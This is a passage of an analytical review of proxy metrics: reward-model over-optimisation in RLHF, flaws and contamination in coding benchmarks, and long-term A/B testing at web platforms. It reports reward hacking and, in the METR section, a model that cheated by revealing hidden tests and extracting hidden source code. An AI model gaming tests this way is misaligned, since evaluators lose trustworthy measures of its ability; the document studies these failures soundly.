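Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Suppose that the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A set of *M* comparisons covers at most 2*M* answers and reveals nothing about the rest. At best, then, someone with these data can pick the best of 2*M* answers, and the best of many draws from a bell curve exceeds the average by only about σ times the square root of twice the logarithm of their number. A limit *K* on the KL divergence caps the gain in a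 similar way. Together, the limits give

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *p* is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If *p* is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by only 37 per cent. The formula also implies that letting *K* grow far beyond log(*pM*) brings no further benefit.

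To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log *M* accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, a curve based on log *M* for 99.0 per cent, and a straight line in *M* for 57 per cent. The researchers' own test could not distinguish between the two curves for that proxy, but it favoured √log *M* for the larger proxies when the labels contained no noise. The experiment firmly establishes that returns to data diminish steeply, whichever formula is right.

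The theorem explains the ceiling but not why quality falls. In the construction that nearly reaches the ceiling, the proxy is the best possible estimate of quality given the data. Optimising such an estimate harder never lowers average quality, but real reward models are not best possible estimates. The experiment only selected or reweighted answers already written by an unchanged language model, so it did not test whether the formula holds when developers train the model. It also did not test the formula with judgements from people.

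### More accurate judges can be worse trainers

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. That accuracy is itself a proxy for how well the reward model will work in training, and the most accurate model may not work best.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested this on creative writing. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one, and used its verdicts to train smaller judges. Some judges gave a verdict directly, and others wrote out their reasoning first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when the researchers used the judges to train language models to write stories, the models trained with direct judges reached a higher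 peak quality, as rated by the gold model, in seven of eight matched settings.

The ratings are Elo scores, and on the usual scale a 300-point lead means winning about 85 per cent of the time. A language model trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked at 803 points and then fell to 501. By the same stage, a language model trained with an untrained version of that judge had reached 542, although the untrained judge was 60 per cent accurate and the trained one 83 per cent. Stopping the judge's training early sometimes produced a judge that was less accurate but better for training language models.

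A likely reason is that the fixed test contains stories by people, while during training a judge has to compare stories by a language model that keeps changing. Raychev and colleagues did not measure the judges' accuracy on those stories, so this remains a hypothesis. The two kinds of judge also learned by different training methods, so the results do not show that reasoning is harmful. A limited follow-up with another learned judge was inconclusive. The study is useful for its narrower finding that a ranking of judges by accuracy can reverse once developers optimise against them.

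### Penalties, early stopping and ensembles

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking as a situation where, past some threshold, true reward falls while proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising. Developers could avoid this by stopping at the threshold, but they need some measurements of true reward to find it, because the proxy score doesn't show where it is.

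When Gao and colleagues varied the usual penalty on KL divergence, they found that it made training settle earlier but did not change the gold score at any given divergence, so it is not a clear improvement on stopping training early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, which increased only the apparent gain. They caution that the result may depend on their particular settings.

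Another remedy is to train several reward models and average their scores. A more conservative rule takes the lowest score, so that an answer cannot score well by exploiting a flaw in just one model. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which conservative rules substantially reduced over-optimisation, particularly when many of the training labels were wrong. Ensembles worked better when their members had separate pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) than when they differed only in the final stage. Even then, some failures remained because every member made the same mistake.

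*Reusing Embeddings* (2025) reproduced the benefit by averaging ten small models, but found that it shrank when fewer than 5 per cent of the labels were wrong. That would make sense if much of what an ensemble removes is noise from bad labels. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), a conservative ensemble can also lower performance, presumably because it gives low scores to good answers that one member underrates.

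### Collecting new judgements

The best-supported remedy is to keep collecting judgements on the answers the language model currently writes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, they generated new pairs of answers, labelled them with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model and optimised a language model against it.

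In the first round, quality collapsed at high divergence despite a small KL penalty, and the gold score fell below its starting level of about zero. By the fourth round, every way of combining the reward models or the data from earlier rounds kept the score positive over the same range. Training each new reward model on the pooled data from all rounds worked best. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the newest one, although ensembles improved considerably with reward models of 160 million parameters. Some over-optimisation remained after all four rounds, and most methods gained little after the third.

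The results also depended on where each round started, and going back to the original language model was the most reliable choice. In one variant, each round continued from the previous round's optimised model, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. An improved reward model could not undo the earlier damage, partly because the language model's answers had become too similar to offer many alternatives.

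Gao and colleagues had used their formula to predict the benefit of new rounds. If *k* rounds each cover an equal share of the distance *d*, the final gold score should rise by β*d* log *k*, so a second round adds 0.69β*d* and a fourth adds only 0.29β*d*. The diminishing gains in the later experiment fit that pattern. But the calculation assumes that each round continues from the previous round's language model, which was the arrangement that failed, so the formula doesn't explain why the successful version worked.

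### What a synthetic gold standard leaves out

All of these experiments measure how far a proxy departs from a larger model's scores, but not how far the larger model departs from what people want. In the story-writing study, the gold model learned to predict readers' votes, and a smaller judge, which supplied the reward, learned to predict the gold model's verdicts. The gold model's predictions matched the votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs. Nobody checked how well its verdicts matched readers' preferences on the stories it had to rate, which language models wrote after optimisation.

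If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, training can make answers tediously long while both scores rise. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up misses such errors, including cases where people choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. The experiments are still good evidence about the shape of the curve, which recurs with different gold models and training methods. But they are weak evidence about where it would peak for real users, because an error common to both models would make the gold score peak too late.

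### Passing tests and merging code

Programming benchmarks use tests as a proxy for useful code. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the project's code from before the repair. It has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code, that passes tests it cannot see. Some of these tests fail until the fault is fixed, and others check that the rest of the program still works.

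A project's maintainers, who decide which patches to accept, apply a higher standard. To compare the two standards, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 problems. The maintainers did not know whether each patch came from a person or a model. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted 68 per cent of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another, or with past decisions, about what is good enough.

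METR allowed for this by dividing every acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a rate of 34 per cent becomes an adjusted score of 50 per cent. On this scale, the models scored 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests (standard error 2.7 points). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

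Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others had passed the tests but broke other parts of the program or did not properly fix the fault, so the gap is not only a matter of taste. METR also counted how many patches were at least 80 per cent of the way to being acceptable, and found a similar gap.

The sample is small, and the gap varied from 18 points for one project to 43 for another whose patches a single maintainer reviewed. The five models, none newer than 2025, had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after feedback. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The study is evidence that a pass rate of 60 per cent does not mean a project could use 60 per cent of the patches.

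The effect is larger when METR converts scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the horizon was about 50 minutes by the tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' decisions. The sevenfold difference is a rough estimate because the benchmark has few long tasks and the estimates rely on extrapolation.

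### Audits of the tests

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. OpenAI picked those that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Number of problems |
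| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests demand details of a particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features that the description omits | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name is not in the problem description, so a model that fixes the bug but gives the function a different name fails the tests.

OpenAI deliberately chose problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4 per cent of all 500, which is a minimum because this audit did not cover the other 362. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier put the rate of flawed problems at between 5 and 10 per cent. The 362 unexamined problems are unlikely to have tests that reject every correct solution, because o3 passed them consistently. But they could well have tests that are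 too lenient, which are hard to find by auditing failures.

OpenAI also found an error that inflates scores. Its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems, worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. When OpenAI had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each reproduced original repairs or problem descriptions for some tasks, sometimes word for word. This shows that the models had seen some of the material in training, but not how many points each gained from it.

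OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter examined 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 broken (27.4 per cent of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately, which put the number at 249 (34.1 per cent). OpenAI summarised the result as about 30 per cent and withdrew its recommendation.

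Again, the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so they could not find flaws that the filter had missed. They found more lenient tests, which check too little of the requested feature, than the agents did. In 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often blamed such tests, compared with 4.1 per cent for the agents.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70 per cent, so the leading model must have passed some of the broken tasks. The score alone doesn't show whether it benefited from lenient tests, guessed what the hidden tests required or had memorised a solution.

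### Errors in opposite directions

These faults distort a benchmark score in different directions:

| Fault | Score as a measure of useful coding |
| --- | --- |
| Tests reject correct solutions | Too low |
| Tests require features nobody asked for | Too low |
| Tests accept incomplete repairs | Too high |
| The model has seen the solution in training | Too high |
| No test checks readability or the project's conventions | Too high |
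| The model extracts the answer from the test system | Too high |

Errors from overly strict and overly lenient tests do not reliably cancel out. Suppose that a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 10 reject every solution, 10 accept anything and 80 work properly. A model that can solve half of all tasks scores 40 on the sound ones and 10 on the lenient ones, for a correct total of 50. But a model that can solve 90 per cent scores 82, and one that can solve 10 per cent scores 18, so the benchmark understates the strong model's ability and overstates the weak one's. As models improve, overly strict tests account for a growing share of the remaining failures. Exposure to the solutions distorts the comparison further, because it helps some models more than others.

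Fixing only one kind of error can make the score less accurate. If the benchmark's owners removed the 10 impossible tasks and kept the 10 lenient ones, the model that can solve half of all tasks would score 50 out of 90, or 56 per cent. Audits that start from failed attempts tend to make this one-sided correction.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted intermediate work that contained code to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same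 set-up.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same attempts. Counting a cheating attempt as a success treats access to the answer as skill, so the highest estimate overstates what the model can do without cheating. Counting it as a failure may understate that ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Leaving out these attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a long time horizon. The upper end of the resulting interval corresponds to more than five years of full-time work.

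METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to judge that the model was not far ahead of others. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. More attempts under the same rules would narrow the confidence intervals but not settle which rule to use. To settle that, METR would need to know whether the model can solve the same tasks when it has no way to cheat.

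## Randomised experiments on live services

An A/B test measures how a change affects the people who use a service, whereas a benchmark measures what a model can do on a fixed set of tasks. But an A/B test covers only what the company records while the test runs. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, reports that tests on such platforms typically last between three days and three months, while the business outcomes the platforms care about most take a quarter or a year to appear.

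### A bug that raised queries and revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment on Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent and revenue per user by more than 30 per cent. Users searched again when they didn't find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ads looked relevant next to the bad results.

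Bing's executives had set two main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, and the bug helped with both. If queries rose by exactly 10 per cent and revenue by exactly 30 per cent, revenue per query rose by about 18 per cent. The paper doesn't give the number of users or the length of the test, but it describes both increases as significant. The test correctly showed that the bug caused them, but it would have been a mistake to count them as improvements.

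Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly total into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Queries per session should fall, because a good search engine answers people quickly. A fall could also mean that people gave up, so it is an improvement only if they still complete their tasks. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back more often. The number of users is not a useful measure in an A/B test, because the design determines how many people are in each group.

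An invented example shows why the total is so hard to interpret:

| | Normal service | Bug, first month | Bug, some months later | Better results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Sessions per user | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Queries per session | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Total queries | 20,000 | 22,000 | 18,810 | 18,900 |

The totals in the last two columns are almost the same, although users are leaving in one case and getting better answers in the other.

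Bing later made its search results worse on purpose in a controlled experiment, described in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (Song, Shi and Fu, 2013). Users at first put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often. This supports using sessions per user as a measure, but it is still a proxy, because someone who gives up and tries again hours later also adds a session.

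Random assignment also can't correct for a change that affects how data are recorded. In another Microsoft test, extra code made the page slightly slower when users clicked on a result, yet recorded clicks rose. Browsers such as Safari often cancelled the message that logs a click when the user left the page, and the delay gave more of these messages time to arrive. Internet Explorer did not cancel them, so Kohavi and colleagues recommend checking whether an increase in clicks comes only from other browsers.

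### Learned inattention to advertising

Showing more advertisements usually raises revenue immediately, but people may learn to ignore them. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain how Google measured this learning on its search pages. The difficulty was separating a slow change in users from the much larger immediate effect of showing different advertisements.

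The researchers used two designs. In the first, two groups saw different advertisements for a few months and then the same ones, so any remaining difference had to come from what they had seen before. This design gives no answer until the treatment ends, so the researchers added a second. Each day they showed the new version to a fresh random sample of people who normally saw the old one, and compared them with people who had been seeing the new version all along. Both groups saw the same pages that day and differed only in their past experience.

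Suppose a site shows 10 per cent more advertisements and users at first click on the same share of them as before, so clicks rise by 10 per cent. Three months later, users new to the busier pages click on 5 per cent of the advertisements, but those who have seen these pages throughout click on only 4.5 per cent, so they have become 10 per cent less willing to click. Total clicks are now 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99 times their original level, a fall of 1 per cent despite the extra advertisements.

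Across ten changes to Google's system, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly along an exponential curve. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the full report of the research, found that this willingness could rise or fall depending on the quality of the advertisements people had previously seen or clicked on, including the pages these led to.

Google changed its advertising auction in 2011 to account for this long-term effect, and cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say the cut was good for users and for the business, but don't quantify either benefit in their summary. The experiments are strong evidence that people learn to ignore poor advertisements, but weaker evidence about satisfaction, because the researchers measured clicks and inferred satisfaction from the quality of the advertisements.

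Google's studies usually lasted about three months, which may be too short for other services. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of an older, 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora, in which the effects of showing more ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

### Fewer notifications

Facebook ran a test for more than a year in which it sent users only the notifications it considered relevant. According to Sigerson and colleagues, time spent on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. In a test of ordinary length, the change would have looked like a failure. Sigerson and colleagues give neither the number of users nor the size of either effect. Meta claimed in the title of its 2022 post on the subject that satisfaction also rose, but time spent alone could not establish that.

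They also list other long-run results from before 2026:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook removes some ranking penalties for low-quality content, such as clickbait | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in a comparison group after three months |
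| Pinterest introduces badges | Daily active users up 7% | Daily active users up 2.5% |

The Facebook and YouTube results changed sign, but Pinterest's gain only shrank. A likely reason for the reversals is that low-quality content attracts clicks immediately but drives people away gradually. The workshop's participants also expected reversals in some pricing experiments and in games that charge players too aggressively.

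The click rate on notifications can mislead even in the short run. Meta (2022) found that when Instagram chose recipients by their predicted chance of clicking, many of its daily digests went to active users who would have seen the same stories anyway. The digests got many clicks but added little. Withholding them from a random half of these users would show how much the digests added.

Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) reports a significant cut in daily notifications and a higher click rate. Fewer interruptions may well be good for users, but the click rate is poor evidence of that. Suppose 1,000 notifications get 50 clicks, and the service drops the 500 weakest, which got ten of those clicks. The click rate rises from 5 to 8 per cent, although total clicks fall to 40 and nobody likes the remaining notifications any better. Spotify's *Capturing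 behavior*, a lesson on choosing metrics, warns against this comparison because the change determines who is in the group being measured. Counting clicks per user across everyone in the test would avoid the problem.

### Experiments published in 2025 and 2026

A recent experiment shows that a recommendation algorithm's learning can reverse the intended effect of a change. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a "sleep reminder" campaign on a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted the ranking of videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent in the treatment group, and overall use by 2.18 per cent. Use remained higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

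Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they wanted. In their account, when these users watched the reminders, the algorithm learned about their taste and recommended more celebrity videos. The campaign would have looked like a success if the platform had judged it by how many people watched the reminders. Random assignment makes it convincing that the reminders increased use of the app. The explanation is less certain because it relies on patterns in what the algorithm recommended and which users responded most. The main results are also about app use, not sleep.

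In other recent tests, longer-term measures improved as the companies had hoped. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test at Pinterest with about 12 million users in each group. A ranking system designed to encourage people to return to content raised several measures of returning and clicking by 0.95 to 1.42 per cent. The increase was larger for returns within a week than for returns on the same day. In *Impatient Bandits* (2025), a system used early signs of interest to decide which new shows to recommend. The researchers counted the minutes people spent on each show over 60 days and found that minutes per recommendation had increased. The early signs were useful proxies there, probably because they helped the system find shows that kept their audience.

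The gains from ranking by predicted engagement can also last longer. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms kept some users on mainly chronological feeds. These users spent substantially less time on the service and were less likely to keep using it, and the difference lasted for months or years. The normal rankings also used other signals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicted engagement. But it is evidence against the idea that gains from engagement ranking always disappear after a few weeks.

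A long-term average can still hide a loss if people leave. Simionato, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, point out that a change may look good at first and neutral later while reducing total value. Suppose 1,000 users each spend ten hours a month on a service. If a change drives away 100 of them and the rest continue as before, the average for active users is still ten hours, but the total falls from 10,000 hours to 9,000. The company would see the loss if it included the users who left in the average, at zero hours each.

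### A better song and a bigger button

A north-star metric is the slow measure that a company treats as its real goal. At Spotify, it is often long-term retention, meaning whether people keep using the service. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Proxy Metrics Break*, explains that teams can't wait months for each result, so they may use a faster proxy, such as how many songs people "like". Someone who likes a song probably intends to hear it again.

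A team could raise this number by recommending better music or by making the "like" button bigger. An invented example shows the difference for 100 songs that a user hears:

| | Before | Better music | Bigger button |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Songs the user loves | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Button presses on loved songs | 10 | 15 | 14 |
| Button presses on other songs | 8 | 7 | 16 |
| Total likes | 18 | 22 | 30 |

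The bigger button increases likes far more, although the music is no better. A team that chose between the two projects by likes would pick the button.

Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, writes that he has seen teams raise a proxy by 20 per cent and later find that the north-star metric had barely moved. He published this account without data, on a site that sells Spotify's testing software. In a similar example from Spotify's lesson on metrics, likes rise by 60 per cent and 90-day retention stays the same, but the lesson doesn't identify an experiment, so the figures are probably illustrative. The mechanism is still plausible and doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

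The bigger button could also benefit the user in the example, who saves four more loved songs and can find them again. But the user's library also has 16 unloved songs instead of eight, and clutter may make people less likely to return. Schultzberg accepts that raising a proxy directly would work if the proxy caused the better outcome, but says companies can rarely be sure that it does.

He advises designing changes for the long-term goal and using likes only to check whether the changes are working. Sigerson and colleagues describe what can happen otherwise. If a team learns that people active after seven days tend to be active after 60, it can send everyone a notification every seven days. Seven-day activity then rises, but it no longer predicts 60-day activity as it did before.

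### Several proxies, guardrails and holdouts

Schultzberg recommends using several different proxies, arguing that a team is less likely to inflate all of them without creating real value. This helps only if the proxies don't share a weakness. Likes and playlist additions could both rise when the app prompts people to save songs, much as the reward models in an ensemble can all make the same mistake. Counting how often people later play the songs they liked would be a better check. Spotify's *What is a Proxy Metric?* describes how the company's search team similarly checks whether people who clicked on a result went on to use what they found.

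A guardrail metric is one that a team watches so that a gain elsewhere doesn't hide harm. For example, *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, explains that Bing later weighed revenue against measures of user experience, including sessions per user. The chapter describes a change that raised revenue dramatically without significantly worsening those measures. Bing could not have distinguished that change from the bug by looking at revenue alone.

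Guardrail metrics work only if they cover the relevant harm. If a team measures speed only for requests that succeed, a fourfold increase in failed requests can go unnoticed, so Spotify recommends also tracking the success rate of all requests.

A guardrail must also be precise enough to detect the harm. For two groups of *n* users, the 95 per cent margin of error for a percentage change is roughly

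1.96 × *CV* × √(2/*n*),

where *CV* is the standard deviation divided by the average. If *CV* is 1.5, a test with 100,000 users in each group has a margin of 1.3 percentage points. A loss of half a per cent in sessions per user would probably go undetected. With ten million users in each group, the margin is 0.13 points.

Running the test for longer may not help. Kohavi and colleagues found that over a month, the variation in sessions per user grew faster than the average, which almost cancelled the benefit of the additional users. They recommend including more users per day instead. A smaller service may not have enough users for that, so a finding of "no significant harm" on its guardrail may be only weak evidence that the change did no harm.

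The third remedy is a holdout, a group that keeps the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one. Spotify often leaves 10 per cent of users on the old version for several weeks, then compares the two groups on measures such as retention after six weeks. This is the most convincing of Schultzberg's remedies because it measures an outcome much closer to the goal. A 10/90 split has a margin of error about 1.7 times as large as an equal split of the same users, but it lets most people have the new version sooner.

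Six weeks may still be too short. The workshop's participants estimated that on social media, a ranking change takes about a month to have half its eventual effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a test would measure about 15 per cent of it after one week, 62 per cent after six weeks and 98 per cent after six months. A six-week holdout would therefore measure most of a steady effect, but it could miss a reversal like the one in Facebook's notification test.

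Some companies keep holdouts for far longer. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes research that used a Facebook holdout group over nine years to study the value of an ad-free service to users. Researchers can use such groups to measure the combined effect of many changes, but they can't easily isolate the effect of any one. Short tests include too many heavy users because people who don't open the app during the test are left out.

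Even a perfect holdout experiment would not settle whether users are better off if it measured only retention, since people may keep returning out of habit. A company could survey users in both groups to find out, as Meta has done when testing changes to ranking.

### Which experiments become public

Large platforms each run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues, and outsiders read about very few of them. Reversals make good stories, and the workshop's participants thought the public literature exaggerates how common they are. If one test in a thousand reversed, a company running 10,000 tests a year would still have ten examples to choose from. Kohavi and colleagues could not find a Microsoft experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction as users got used to a change.

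Companies also have reasons to publish results that suit them. Google's advertising study and Meta's account of its notification test both conclude that treating users better was good for business. A company that found the opposite, and kept a profitable change that users disliked, would be unlikely to publish that result. The one-month result for Facebook's ranking penalties is an exception because it comes from a 2019 internal document.

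Early losses may reverse more often than companies realise, because teams usually stop tests that start badly. Kohavi and colleagues recommended this, arguing that there is little value in extending a test if its result is significantly negative after a couple of weeks. Under that rule, YouTube could have abandoned its demotion of "trashy" videos before watch time recovered. Sigerson and colleagues note that long-run data therefore contain few changes with large early losses. A company could estimate how often such losses reverse by continuing a random sample of the tests it would normally stop, although some users would have a worse service in the meantime.

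## Testing a proxy against archives of past experiments

A company that has run hundreds of A/B tests can use them to check a proxy. For each past test, analysts estimate the effects on the proxy and on the north-star metric, then plot one against the other. If the changes that raised clicks most also tended to raise retention most, clicks are probably a reasonable stand-in for retention in the next test.

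The correlation between treatment effects across past experiments can have the opposite sign to the correlation across users. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, use clickbait as an example. Clicks and purchases may correlate positively across users because keen shoppers do more of both. But making headlines more like clickbait can raise clicks and reduce purchases, so the effects correlate negatively across tests of such changes. Only the correlation between effects helps a company decide which version to launch, so the archive seems to offer a way to avoid the surrogate paradox.

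### Shared sampling error

The difficulty is that analysts never see the true effects, only estimates of them. When a company splits users at random, one group will contain slightly more keen shoppers by luck. If that is the group with the new version, the test will overstate the effect on clicks and the effect on purchases together. The two errors correlate because both estimates come from the same users. Across an archive,

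observed covariance = covariance of true effects + covariance of sampling errors.

If each test divides *n* users equally between two versions, the last term is 4/*n* times the covariance between the two metrics across users.

Suppose that clicks have a standard deviation of 10 across users, purchases have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5, which makes the covariance 5. Suppose too that the archive consists of clickbait tests. Their true effects have a standard deviation of 0.02 clicks and 0.005 purchases per user, and every gain in clicks brings a proportionate loss in purchases. The true correlation between effects is therefore −1, and analysts would see the following (covariances in ten-thousandths):

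| Users per test | True effects | Sampling errors | Observed covariance | Observed correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | −1 | +2 | +1 | +0.19 |
| 200,000 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 million | −1 | +0.2 | −0.8 | −0.53 |
| 10 million | −1 | +0.02 | −0.98 | −0.93 |

With 100,000 users per test, clicks wrongly look like a mildly good sign. Running more tests of that size would only make the analysts more confident in that conclusion.

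If none of the tests had changed anything, every measured effect would be sampling error, and the correlation across tests would be about 0.5, the same as across users. Larger tests would not lower this correlation, because the errors in both metrics shrink together. The proxy would seem valid even though no test had affected anybody. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) notes that Meta warned of this in guidance from 2022.

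### Corrections at Netflix and Google

Bibaut and colleagues, working at Netflix, estimate the sampling-error term and subtract it. They can estimate it very precisely because it depends on how the two metrics vary together across users, and Netflix has millions of users. The simple version assumes that this relationship is about the same in every test. A slower version, which leaves out one user at a time, drops that assumption.

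Bibaut and colleagues tried the correction on 96 comparisons between a new version and a control. Without it, the line relating short-term effects to long-term ones was about 50 per cent steeper when they cut each test from 15 million users to 1 million. A team running the smaller tests would have overestimated the long-term effect associated with a gain in the proxy. The correction reduced the median error in the covariance by about 63 per cent. But they had no independent record of the true effects, so they measured this error against their own corrected estimate from the full-size tests. The result is good evidence that the method gives similar answers for small and large tests, but weaker evidence that those answers are right.

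Multiplying a change's effect on the proxy by a correct slope predicts its whole effect on retention if the change affects retention only through the proxy. If changes also affect retention directly, in ways unrelated to their effect on the proxy, the product predicts only the part of the effect that occurs through the proxy.

At Google, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, fitted a statistical model that treats each measured effect as a true effect plus noise of known size. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its *measured* effect and the *true* effect on the north star:

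quality = *r* / √(1 + *N*/*V*).

Here *r* is the correlation between the true effects, *N* is the variance of the sampling error in the proxy's effect, and *V* is the variance of the proxy's true effects across tests. *N* shrinks as a test gets larger, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test. Suppose proxy A has an *r* of 0.8 and proxy B has an *r* of 0.5. In a test with a million users, A's *N* is nine times its *V*, while B's *N* equals its *V*.

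| Users in the test | Quality of A | Quality of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 10 million | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 100 million | 0.77 | 0.50 |

A company should use B in its small tests and A in its large ones.

Tripuraneni and colleagues applied the method to 307 tests of a recommendation system, most with between a million and 100 million users. They combined three metrics, using weights that varied with the size of each test, and checked the result on tests they had not used for fitting. One of their scores rises when the proxy and the long-term metric show significant effects in the same direction, and falls when they show significant effects in opposite directions. The combined proxy scored 0.67, while a combination with fixed weights and the best single metric both scored 0.61. However, the single metric gave a significant result in only 6 per cent of tests, compared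 with 18 per cent for the combinations.

The combined proxy's quality was only 0.30. In Tripuraneni and colleagues' model, that means its measured effect has the same sign as the true long-term effect in about 60 per cent of tests, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Many of those tests presumably had effects close to zero, where the sign matters little. The combined proxy was still the best of the options they compared on a large archive of experiments.

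When a test is large enough to measure the north star directly, a company can combine that measurement with the proxy. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) derives a rule for weighting the two. The weights depend on the size of the test, and at any given size the proxy gets more weight if its true effects covary more strongly with those of the north star. The paper also points out that a company with an excellent proxy should run more, smaller tests.

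### Zalando's archive of 262 experiments

These corrections aim to better estimate how true effects vary together, but a company choosing a proxy needs to rank the candidates correctly. Provenzano, who works at the online retailer Zalando, studied whether removing the shared error improves that ranking.

The archive contains 262 experiments on one consumer platform, with a median of 2.25 million customers in each group. The study ranks 69 candidate proxies, made up of 14 individual metrics and 55 combinations of them. The north star metric is profit during the experiment and the four weeks after it.

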